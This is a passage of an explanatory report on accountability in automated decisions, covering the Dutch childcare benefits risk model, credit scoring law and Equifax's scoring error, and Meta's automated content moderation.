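In a second *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the ministry told parliament that the model took no automatic decisions about entitlement, because staff always assessed the application. That was true, and Dutch caseworkers did examine the files, unlike the invented lender's officers, who refused red files without opening them. But the software had already determined who would wait for money and who might have to produce papers, and the caseworkers did not know enough to question the selection.

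Suppose two parents each leave a small part of their childcare bill unpaid, and the model selects only one for investigation. A caseworker finds the shortfall, stops that parent's benefit and writes a decision that cites the law. The other parent receives the usual payment and may hear nothing until the agency settles the year's benefit, if then. The first parent's file contains the legal reason for stopping the benefit, but neither file records why the two parents were treated differently.

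In 2024 the finance ministry asked the regulator how European limits on fully automated decisions applied to the selection of tax returns for manual checks. The regulator answered in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024) that any choice a system makes that has consequences for an individual is a decision. Selecting someone's return for a check and not selecting it are therefore both decisions. A system that marks 1% of applications as risky has profiled all of them.

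This does not make every selection illegal, because the limits apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The regulator thought ordinary checks usually don't have such effects, even if they take up someone's time or make a real error more likely to be found. But a greater chance of serious consequences can be enough, as can lasting or recurring effects. The regulator also held that human review counts only if the official understands how the selection works and how it influences the outcome. It was writing about tax returns and had not investigated any actual cases, but the childcare caseworkers would have failed this test because they knew neither the score nor the reason for it.

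### Nationality as an indicator

The model raised the scores of applicants who were not Dutch. The ministry explained that the agency had included nationality because of the Bulgarian fraud, and because staff had found that foreign applicants sometimes struggled to apply and made more mistakes. On the May 2018 scorecard, the two possible answers on nationality were nine points apart.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled in July 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, which none of the model's indicators recorded. The regulator later fined the finance minister €2.75 million. According to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, the fine also covered data on dual nationality that the tax authority should have deleted in January 2014.

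The agency had removed the nationality indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, before the ruling, because it no longer helped to predict errors. The agency would presumably have kept the indicator if it had still helped.

Dropping the question would not necessarily have removed its influence. Another indicator used the age of an applicant's citizen service number to show how long the person had been in the country, and the ministry did not acknowledge until April 2022 that this was linked to nationality. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021), a human rights analysis of the scandal, calls such an indicator a proxy, a seemingly neutral feature that correlates with a protected characteristic.

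Amnesty argued that racial profiling was part of the system's design. This argument would hold even if foreign applicants made more mistakes on average, because a model that uses the average treats each foreign parent as a greater risk before anyone has read that parent's file. In *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva therefore called for a binding ban on using nationality, ethnicity or proxies for them in risk scores used to find fraud suspects.

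The ministry replied that nationality alone could never lead to selection. It analyzed about 79,000 people whom caseworkers had checked for either benefit between 2014 and 2019, and found that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. This may be partly because people on low incomes receive the largest benefits, but the ministry accepted that it could not rule out bias.

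### What the law did

A high score would have done far less damage under a milder law. In *Unprecedented injustice*, the House of Representatives of the States General (2020) condemned the "all or nothing" approach, under which a parent could lose the full benefit over a small error. Legislators had included no hardship clause, and the administrative courts upheld the approach until October 2019. Officials at the social affairs ministry had warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for uninformed parents.

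Parents whom the agency accused of "malice or gross negligence" could also lose the chance to repay in instalments. The agency applied this label to 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare applications the model had selected. In some periods a debt above a certain amount led directly to the label, so the agency was judging parents' intentions by how much they owed.

| What happened to the parent | What determined it |
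|---|---|
| An investigation | The risk score and the number of free caseworkers |
| A finding of error | A caseworker's check under strict rules |
| The size of the repayment | The "all or nothing" approach |
| Refusal of a payment plan | The "malice or gross negligence" label |

The 2020 inquiry focused so heavily on the law partly because parliament had left blacklists and risk profiles out of its remit. A second inquiry covered them in its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Tweede Kamer, 2024). It again blamed badly designed legislation and the treatment of small errors as fraud, but it also found that the government's use of data had violated rights to privacy and equal treatment. The inquiry criticised the model because it lacked statistically relevant indicators and did not correct for bias. It also pointed out that the agency had built the model to find errors, then confused the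 risk of error with the risk of fraud.

For its 2024 study, Toeslagen compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 from other checks, and found no sign that caseworkers had treated the model's selections more harshly. Caseworkers had phoned applicants or third parties in 140 of the model's files, compared with 83 of the others. One of the two comparison groups was unsuitable, though the childcare group was more useful. More importantly, the agency had already selected everyone in the study for checks, so the comparison cannot show how being selected affected parents.

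Of the more than 80,000 people whom the model selected, the government has recognised about 5,500 as victims of the scandal. Amnesty attributed tens of thousands of false accusations to the model's design, which seems too strong given this number. The tax authority also found parents to investigate in other ways, including through group investigations of childcare providers. If it had chosen parents at random, the same law would still have ruined some of them, but foreigners and single parents would have borne less of the harm.

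### The blacklist and the wider use of scores

Until February 2020, the tax authority also kept a blacklist of 270,000 possible fraudsters, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). An anonymous report from an angry neighbour could be enough to put someone on it, according to the NL Times article *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*. People could not get off the list, and many employees could consult it. Staff used it to assess tax returns and to register requests for information from others, according to the lawyers van Aar and van der Bruggen. Those listed faced intense supervision, though JURIST reported in *Netherlands data protection watchdog finds tax authority violated GDPR* (2021) that the data were often inaccurate, out of date or unrelated to fraud.

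In April 2022 the regulator fined the tax authority €3.7 million, a record at the time, according to the Associated Press's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The fine covered six violations. One was that the authority had no statutory basis for processing the data, according to the EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*.

The blacklist, FSV, was separate from the model, and high scores do not seem to have commonly put people on it. Toeslagen registered 28 of the 1,200 sampled applicants in FSV within a year of the model selecting them, compared with 34 of the 1,200 applicants from other checks.

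Toeslagen shared the model's scores. A team that screened reports of abuse added them to its assessments, which it could pass to fraud teams and to investigators of organised fraud. The agency also used the scores to choose addresses for joint projects with other bodies, and in its own inquiries into cases connected with terrorist financing. The score estimated the chance of an error in a benefit application, which is a poor guide to either purpose. In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that Toeslagen did not use the model in its investigations of organised fraud, but had to correct this four months later. The accountancy firm PwC found in 2023 that sharing the scores with partner bodies had not directly led to cuts in benefits.

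### What the authority could reconstruct

In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it held no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of Toeslagen withdrew these answers as incorrect or incomplete. Nextens reports in *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* that the regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax authority had misled his investigators several times.

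Some of the evidence no longer existed. The tax authority said it had used the nationality indicator since 2013, but it had no records of the model's training before March 2016, so the regulator could confirm the indicator's use only from then on. An employee, citing privacy law, deleted the searches he had run on applicants' nationality, and nobody could establish how often he had run them or what the agency had done with the results.

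When parliament demanded the model in 2021, the ministry sent more than 70 documents but could not guarantee that they were complete, because staff had not kept most of them in central archives. The agency could still count the people the model had selected, but it could not reconstruct the selections. In its 2024 study, it took no position on whether they had been justified.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

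The city of Amsterdam examined its model, Smart Check, before relying on it. According to the city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, the model used 15 data points to identify welfare applications that needed further investigation, and an employee then checked them. The city trained the model on past applications and tested it for bias on characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. It also committed to deciding, after a pilot, whether the new method was better for residents. By contrast, Toeslagen had evaluated its model's technical performance and yield but, according to the ministry, did not properly examine the model's purpose and overall results until late 2019.

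The first tests showed bias, and the city revised the model. According to *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* on The Digital Speaker, the early version unfairly targeted migrants and men, and the revised version unfairly targeted Dutch nationals and women. The Digital Speaker is a speaker's blog and therefore a weak source, but the Rainforest Journalism Fund confirms that a bias against women remained when the city tried the system on real applicants, and that the city then scrapped it.

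The city stopped Smart Check during the pilot, and bias was only one of the reasons. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* obtained several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants. According to the Pulitzer Center's account of their investigation, the pilot showed that the system was neither fair nor effective enough, although the city had followed recommended practice and spent a great deal of time and money. Correcting the model for some groups apparently moved the bias to others. The city could see this because it had kept the versions and measured their results.

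### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Other Dutch risk models have had similar problems. In March 2025 the finance ministry published an investigation by the consultancy KPMG into the tax authority's Risk Analysis Model. The ministry concluded that the authority had broken privacy and security rules in using the model, according to the regulator's *Onderzoek naar RAM en de ‘met RAM vergelijkbare systemen’* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025).

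In August 2025, five years after Toeslagen shut down its childcare model, the regulator urged the tax authority to plan a review of its automated selection tools. *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) set a deadline of 1 December for the plan. The tax authority would have to test the tools for discrimination and, according to the annex, assess whether automated selection needed its own legal basis. The annex also raised the question of whether there was meaningful human review between selection and its consequences.

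The government told the Tweede Kamer (2025) that the norms for automated risk selection had not yet settled. It still considers such tools useful for finding cases that need attention. At the end of 2024, Toeslagen was testing a new selection model for rent benefit, on the grounds that it receives too many applications to check all by hand.

In June 2026, Amnesty International (2026) published what it called the first comprehensive assessment of risk profiling against international human rights standards. Amnesty concluded that automated profiling had led to human rights violations in many cases. Its examples include Dutch social fraud detection, Danish benefit fraud investigations and the French system for residence permits.

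## Credit scoring: the refusal made by a supplier's number

The Dutch benefits agency owned the model that selected parents for investigation, but a bank often refuses a loan because of a score it bought from another company. The bank may not know how that company calculated the score, and the company may never learn what happened to the applicant.

### From a missed payment to a refusal letter

Suppose a woman disputes a bill with her phone company and misses several payments. The company reports the missed payments to a credit bureau, a firm that collects information about people's debts and sells it to lenders, landlords and employers. Two years later she applies for a loan. The bureau's software computes a set of attributes from her file, such as whether she has ever been 60 days late with a payment. A scoring model converts the attributes into a risk score of 575. The lender's software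 refuses anyone below 580, and she receives a letter that gives late payments as the reason.

It is hard to say where in this sequence somebody decided to refuse her. The phone company only reported a debt. The bureau calculated an estimate without knowing what the lender would do with it. The lender had set the same cut-off for every applicant before she applied. If a decision requires a person to reach a conclusion, as the majority held in Joseph Pintarich's tax case, then perhaps nobody made a decision about her.

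The score and the cut-off together settled the outcome. The woman would have got the loan if her score had been five points higher or the cut-off five points lower. The cut-off is the decision rule, and the lender can change it. But the assessment of her is in the score, which the lender usually cannot recalculate. The lender and the score's supplier could both answer her questions honestly, and she might still not understand the refusal.

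### SCHUFA and the meaning of "decision"

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that sells credit scores. SCHUFA assigns each person to a group of people with comparable characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group has. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

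OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected it in June 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU answered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment.

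The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. The court treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

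The prohibition applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and its effects are serious enough. The GDPR does not define a decision, but its preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and allows that a decision "may include a measure". The CJEU concluded that the word was broad enough to cover a credit score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. On the score's effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that the bank almost always refused the loan when a consumer's score was too low. The CJEU therefore held that calculating the score is itself a decision when the score plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit.

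If the court had counted only the bank's refusal as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank might have owed her one, but it generally would not have had the information to provide it. The court saw a risk that companies could get around Article 22 in this way, because the score would count only as preparation.

This was the court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The commentary's title slightly overstates the ruling, because whether a score counts as a decision depends on how heavily the lender relies on it. Suppose a bureau sells the same score to two banks. One refuses nearly everyone below a certain number, and the other reads every file and often lends to people with low scores. On the court's reasoning, the bureau makes a decision about the first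 bank's applicants but probably not about the second's. The bureau can't tell which rules apply to it unless it knows how each bank's staff use the score. Australian organizations face the same difficulty when they judge whether a score is a key factor in a human's decision.

The CJEU also relied on the Wiesbaden court's findings about how lenders behaved and did not investigate this itself. A bureau in another case could argue that its customers weigh scores differently.

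The judgment did not make credit scoring illegal either. It sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court, which, according to the law firm Michalsons, had to decide whether a German exemption allowed scoring based solely on an automated decision. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts about the exemption, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. SCHUFA had told the CJEU that the dispute was pointless because it had already erased the score OQ was asking about, but the court rejected this objection.

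### What the applicant must be told

The CJEU returned to the subject on 27 February 2025, in a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK's credit score was good, according to the consumer law blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the score alone would not have explained the refusal. According to the Maltese data protection regulator, IDPC, an Austrian court had already ruled that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The remaining question was how much the company had to tell her.

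According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let a person understand and challenge the automated decision. The judgment, quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires the company to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A general leaflet about how credit scores work would therefore not be enough.

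The company does not have to hand over the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. But it can no longer withhold information just by declaring it a trade secret. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the company must inform an authority or a court, which then balances the company's interests against the applicant's. SCHUFA gave OQ a score and a broad outline of the method but refused to go further, a reply that would probably fail this test.

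These rulings help applicants by putting the duty to explain on the company that has the information. They help less with the cut-off, because a bureau can describe how it assessed someone but may not know what score the phone operator required or why. An applicant might still need explanations from both companies and would have to fit them together herself.

### Three weeks of wrong scores at Equifax

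An explanation of the method is also accurate only if the software follows the method. On 17 March 2022 Equifax, one of the large American credit bureaus, changed the code on a server that calculated scores. Until 8 April, some date-dependent attributes were calculated using a fixed date instead of the current one. If the fixed date had been a year old, for example, a missed payment from 18 months ago would have looked only six months old. Scoring models that worked correctly could still produce wrong scores from these attributes.

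Equifax later found that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low. For 139,000 of them, the error was 25 points or more. These figures come from the *Consent Order* (2025) issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer credit. They leave out people whose scores were too high. The CFPB thought that thousands of people may have been offered worse terms. That is far fewer than 139,000, perhaps because losing 25 points matters only when it takes someone's score below a lender's cutoff. The woman with 575 points would have fallen below one if her correct score was 600.

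Equifax sold lenders inaccurate scores and, in some cases, inaccurate attributes. Other companies' scores that used those attributes could also have been wrong. The CFPB's findings on the error do not record when or how lenders learned of it. A lender would probably not have noticed the error from a single application, because a 575 that should have been 600 looks like any other 575. It might have noticed that its applicants as a group looked slightly worse in mid-March, if anyone was watching for that.

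Applicants were hardly better placed. Someone who suspected a mistake could ask to see her file, but because this error was in the calculation, she might find every entry correct and have nothing to dispute.

Even when an entry was wrong, disputing it often achieved little. Equifax handled about 765,000 disputes a month, mostly through a process that the CFPB described as almost entirely automated. It passed most disputes to the company that had supplied the information, with one or two codes for the type of complaint. That company replied with a two-digit code to keep, change or delete the entry, and in the vast majority of disputes Equifax accepted the reply without review. The phone company in the example would in effect have judged the complaint against itself. Some letters announcing the result told people both that Equifax had verified the information and that it had deleted it.

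Equifax agreed to the order in January 2025, almost three years after the coding error, without admitting or denying the findings. According to the CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, the company had put "test code" on a live scoring server. It had to pay a $15 million penalty, which also covered its handling of disputes and identity theft, so the total does not show how much was for the scoring error.

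Equifax had kept information about past disputes in several systems, and its staff had to reconstruct the results from limited information. The order required Equifax to keep a single record of each dispute for three years, containing everything the consumer and the supplier had sent, every change to the file, and the outcome.

### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, the lender has to explain a refusal, whoever calculated the score. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons to anyone against whom they take "adverse action", such as refusing a loan. The letter giving these reasons is called an adverse action notice. If the refusal is based on a credit bureau's report, section 615(a) of the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the bureau and state that the bureau did not make the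 decision.

That is close to the opposite of the SCHUFA ruling. The applicant always knows whom to ask, but the lender may not understand the score well enough to answer. The CFPB addressed this in a 2022 circular, which said that lenders could not use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give "the specific and accurate reasons" for a refusal, as the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that a lender using artificial intelligence could not pick the nearest reason from the regulator's sample checklist if it did not accurately describe why the applicant was refused.

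The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it gave the same general reasons for all of them. The agency said that it wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so would reduce the burden on companies, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that it did not think anyone's reliance on the documents justified keeping them. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

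The circulars had only interpreted the law, so lenders still owe applicants specific reasons. The cut in enforcement probably matters more than the loss of the circulars. An applicant who reads "late payments" in a refusal letter has almost no way to tell whether late payments actually lowered her score, so she relies on a regulator to check.

Andrew Liput, who runs a company that sells risk management tools, reported a partial reversal in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026). He wrote that the CFPB restated the duty in a new circular in May 2026. A vendor's column is weak evidence of a change in federal policy, but the statute and the regulation require the reasons either way.

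The CFPB changed Regulation B itself in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of which concerns the notices. The most important one here removed the "effects test", under which a neutral rule could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group too heavily. Lenders now have one less reason to check whom their cut-offs refuse, since they needed to do so to know whether they were complying with that test.

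Opponents have challenged the new rule in court at least twice. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued first (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed another suit in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for characteristics that lenders may not use. Applicants' rights can also depend on details they never see. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), a person refused after a check of their rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained the record. Two people refused loans because of the same history of late rent could therefore be entitled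 to different explanations.

Colorado is going further than the federal rules. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show a customer all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or account, and provide a way to correct mistakes. If "all the data" includes the calculated attributes as well as the file, a customer could catch an error like the one at Equifax, such as a record that she missed a payment last autumn when she had not.

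### What banks list, and what they leave out

The Federal Reserve, in its *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, told banks to keep an inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired. It defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into estimates, a definition that easily covers credit scores.

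The full joint guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve (OCC, 2011) described what an entry in a model inventory should contain. It should give the model's purpose, the products it was designed for, its actual or expected use and any restrictions. It should also say whether the model was working properly and when it was last updated. The supervisors thought it useful to list the inputs and their sources, and the outputs and their intended use. An entry should also name the people responsible for developing and validating the model, and give the dates of past and planned checks. One designated party had to keep an inventory for the whole firm, and internal auditors had to assess whether it was accurate and complete.

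This is much more than DEWR, the Australian employment department, had for its benefits software. With it, a bank that heard about an error like Equifax's could look up which of its products used Equifax scores. The guidance also covered models that banks buy. A bank was supposed to ask the supplier for evidence of how the model worked and where it failed, then validate its own use of the model even if it could not see the code. In principle, a bank should know quite a lot about a score it buys, but knowing that a model predicts defaults well across 100,000 customers does not let the bank explain why one of them scored 575.

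An inventory would still leave most questions about a particular refusal unanswered, even if the bank followed the 2011 guidance carefully.

| Question about a refusal | What the inventory entry shows |
|---|---|
| Which score did the bank use? | The model, its purpose and its inputs |
| Which products use the score? | The products, if staff reported each new use |
| Is the score reliable? | Whether it works properly and the dates of checks |
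| What is the cut-off, and who chose it? | Not necessarily anything |
| How many people did the bank refuse because of it? | Nothing |
| Did anyone read the file first? | Nothing |

A bank might use the same score to approve loans, set interest rates and raise card limits, but its model inventory would need only one entry for the score unless a variation required separate validation. The people who keep the inventory would learn about a new use only if somebody told them, and the invented lender's card team might well not have told anyone.

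The 2011 guidance did ask banks to track overrides, cases where staff ignore or reverse a model's output. It said a bank should consider revising a model if staff often overruled it or regularly improved its results by doing so. This is sensible, but it treats only frequent disagreement as a warning. Very few overrides could mean that the model is excellent or that staff have stopped reading the files, as the invented lender's officers did.

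Supervisors replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, describes a model inventory as "common industry practice", whereas the earlier document said banks should have one. It no longer sets out what each entry should contain, beyond enough information to understand the risks. The supervisors expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. In the same month the OCC (2026) rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

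The new definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A cut-off that analysts derived from years of repayment data may therefore still count as part of a model, but one like the invented lender's, which began as a choice of colour, would not, even though it refuses just as many people and has much less to justify it. The supervisors also left generative AI and AI agents out of the guidance because these are new and changing quickly, and told banks to work out suitable controls themselves.

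The guidance was never mainly about applicants. The Federal Reserve now defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and a bank loses very little when it wrongly refuses someone. The bank also has trouble detecting the mistake because, like the hypothetical lender, it never finds out whether that person would have repaid.

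## Content moderation: one reviewer's choice repeated by machine

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, learned 210 times that it had wrongly removed the same cartoon, whereas a lender rarely learns that it refused the wrong person. Meta still left the cartoon on a list of images for its software to delete. The case reached the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations do not.

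### How software moderates a platform

Large platforms use several kinds of moderation software at once. One is the classifier, a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a post is to break a given rule. The platform sets score thresholds, which serve as its decision rules. It might delete posts that score 0.9 or more, send those between 0.6 and 0.9 to a human reviewer, and leave the rest alone. If 1,000 posts score about 0.7 and the scores are accurate, about 300 of them don't break the rule. A platform that lowers its deletion threshold to 0.7 will delete those 300 along with the other 700.

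In 2023, Meta lowered its thresholds for removing posts from Israel and Gaza. It then missed fewer violations but also removed a great deal of harmless material about the war, according to the Oversight Board's September 2024 paper *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. In one case, the software deleted a video of a strike in Gaza and then rejected the user's appeal, relying both times on a classifier score with no human review.

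Matching is an older and simpler method that finds copies of something a person has already judged. According to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, platforms' acknowledged large-scale use of matching against images of child sexual abuse began in 2009. Meta converts an image into a hash, a string of data that software can compare with other images, and stores the hash in a Media Matching Service bank. Depending on the bank, the software may delete every match, cover it with a warning screen, or leave it alone because reviewers have already found it acceptable. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also search old posts.

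A platform can also demote a post, which leaves it online but shows it to fewer people. The Board objected that Meta does this without explanation, so the author may never find out.

Meta then adds a strike to the account for many types of violation. Each strike lasts a year, so one wrong removal can count against someone long afterwards. The first strike usually brings only a warning, but later ones take away features. Users permanently lose access to their accounts after a set number of strikes, or sometimes after a single very serious violation. They also cannot easily look up the rule. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) found that one of Meta's public pages listed a 30-day posting restriction after five strikes, while another page listed it after ten.

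### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon in a comment. The cartoon imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it because it matched an image in an image bank for criminal organizations. In that time, the comment had received three views and no complaints.

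When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal but changed the reason from its policy on dangerous organizations to its policy on incitement to violence. It admitted that both reasons were wrong only after the Board took up the case, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

Meta blamed a human reviewer for mistakenly adding the cartoon to the bank. It also told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters this kind of bank. Either two people made the same mistake or the safeguard failed, and the Board did not settle which in its decision.

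The software had removed the cartoon wherever it found a match. Users appealed 215 of these removals, and reviewers sided with them in 210 cases (98%). The Colombian user was presumably one of the five who lost. Someone who wins an appeal has little reason to take it further, so the mistaken entry probably reached the Board through one of the few appeals that Meta decided wrongly.

### Why the successful appeals did not remove the entry

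In an appeal, a reviewer judges a single post and can restore it, but this does not change the separate entry in the bank. A user who won an appeal and then reposted the cartoon could presumably have had it removed again.

Meta had an alarm that was supposed to warn staff when users kept winning appeals over the same image. It alerted the engineers around the time the Colombian user's comment was removed. When the Oversight Board raised the case a month later, nobody had reviewed the entry. The Board could not tell whether the engineers had informed the people responsible for judging content.

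Meta had a record of the human decision, because the bank held the image's hash and tied it to a policy and an action. But nobody was tracking the decision's effects. Meta needed a lengthy check of its data to find out how many posts the entry had removed. It then barred the Board from publishing the number, saying that the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. Meta also did not measure how accurate its banks were for each content policy.

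In Australia, people who lost their benefits had little chance of discovering that an official had skipped a decision. Meta's users found the mistake and reported it through the proper channel, so better complaints would not have helped. Meta needed someone with the job of counting successful appeals against each bank entry and the authority to delete the entry.

Meta had no single team that could do this for every bank, as its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* explains. Different teams ran the banks under different standards. Some were adopting an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses automated action on an image after a small number of successful appeals until someone reviews it again. A breaker like this on the bank for criminal organizations would probably have stopped the removals long before the 210th successful appeal.

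Outsiders knew too little about the banks to point out the gap. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, could not establish whether Meta kept this bank separate from a database of terrorist material that it shares with other companies (CDT, 2022).

### Which recommendations Meta adopted

The Board made three recommendations after the cartoon case. In a 2024 paper, the Board reviewed these problems and others, and reported the results of its earlier advice.

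| What the Board recommended | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| Recheck bank entries after many successful appeals | Adopted in part, at a different pace for each bank |
| Set a time limit for removing mistaken entries | Agreed to standards for each bank, but no common limit |
| Publish error rates for mistaken bank entries, by policy | Declined |
| Let users explain the context of a post when they appeal | Adopted |
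| Tell users when a single word led to a removal, so that they can edit and repost | Adopted in another form, as a warning before posting |
| Recognise text in images that raise awareness of breast cancer | Adopted in July 2021 |
| Label misleading altered media | Announced plans for wider labelling |

In February 2024 users filed more than seven million appeals against removals for hate speech, and eight in ten used the new option to explain what they had meant. A third of those said the post was a joke. The breast cancer change had a much smaller effect, helping to send 2,500 more posts to human reviewers instead of straight to deletion over 30 days in 2023.

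Meta defended its refusal to publish error rates for the banks by arguing that a later step in moderation may correct an earlier mistake. The argument has some merit, but the cartoon case supports it poorly, because the later step corrected the decisions on 210 posts and left their common cause in place. Meta was generally more willing to accept changes to how it handles a single post than changes that would let outsiders see how well a whole system works. The Oversight Board also wanted independent researchers to have access to data on automated moderation, but described no comparable progress on that request.

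Meta counts the Board's influence more generously. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta wrote that it had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. That figure can include recommendations that Meta explored but never adopted.

### A demotion that promoted posts

Meta's software kept removing the cartoon after reviewers had found the removals wrong. In 2021 Facebook had the opposite problem, when staff believed a decision was in force but it was not. Outside fact-checkers review dubious posts for Facebook, and the News Feed is supposed to show the ones they flag to fewer people. That October, engineers noticed a surge of misinformation. The News Feed was showing some of the flagged posts to more people, and their views had risen by as much as 30% worldwide, according to an internal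 report described in *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media* (Heath, 2022).

The engineers could not find the cause at first. Facebook treated the fault as a high priority, but it lasted until 11 March 2022, according to *‘Massive ranking failure’ meant Facebook showed users nudity, violence, and Russian misinformation* (Smith, 2022). Futurism dates the underlying flaw to 2019, more than a year before anyone noticed its effects.

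Appeals could not have exposed this fault, because readers do not know which posts Facebook means to demote, and authors have no reason to complain about extra readers. Finding it required someone to compare how far demoted posts were spreading with how far they should have spread.

The size of the problem is in dispute. According to the internal report, the fault exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to potential risks, but this is an upper limit, and far fewer of those views would have been of harmful posts. TechHQ reported that a Meta spokesman acknowledged the bug but said the press coverage "vastly overstated" it, because it had no meaningful long-term impact on problematic content. Even if he is right about the long term, Facebook could still have spent half a year promoting posts it had decided to demote.

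### What Meta conceded in 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced changes that it said would allow more speech and reduce mistakes. In December 2024 it had been removing millions of posts a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, excluding measures against large-scale spam, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta kept its automated searches focused on illegal and very harmful content. For lesser violations, it would rely more on user reports before acting.

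By the summer, Meta had cut weekly mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Social Media Today objected that a company will naturally make fewer mistakes if it removes far less content. It also pointed out that Meta's detection of bullying had dropped by 20%, which leaves more bullying for users to see.

Meta's accuracy figures support this objection. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision, the share of removals that are correct, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the figures at about 91% and 92% by the end of June 2026. Roughly one removal in ten was still a mistake, compared with one or two in ten before the changes. If Meta had kept removing as much as before, even a fall from two in ten to one in ten would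 only have halved the number of mistakes. Most of the improvement beyond that must therefore have come from removing less. The comparison is rough, because the 75% figure covers only the United States and the precision figures are global.

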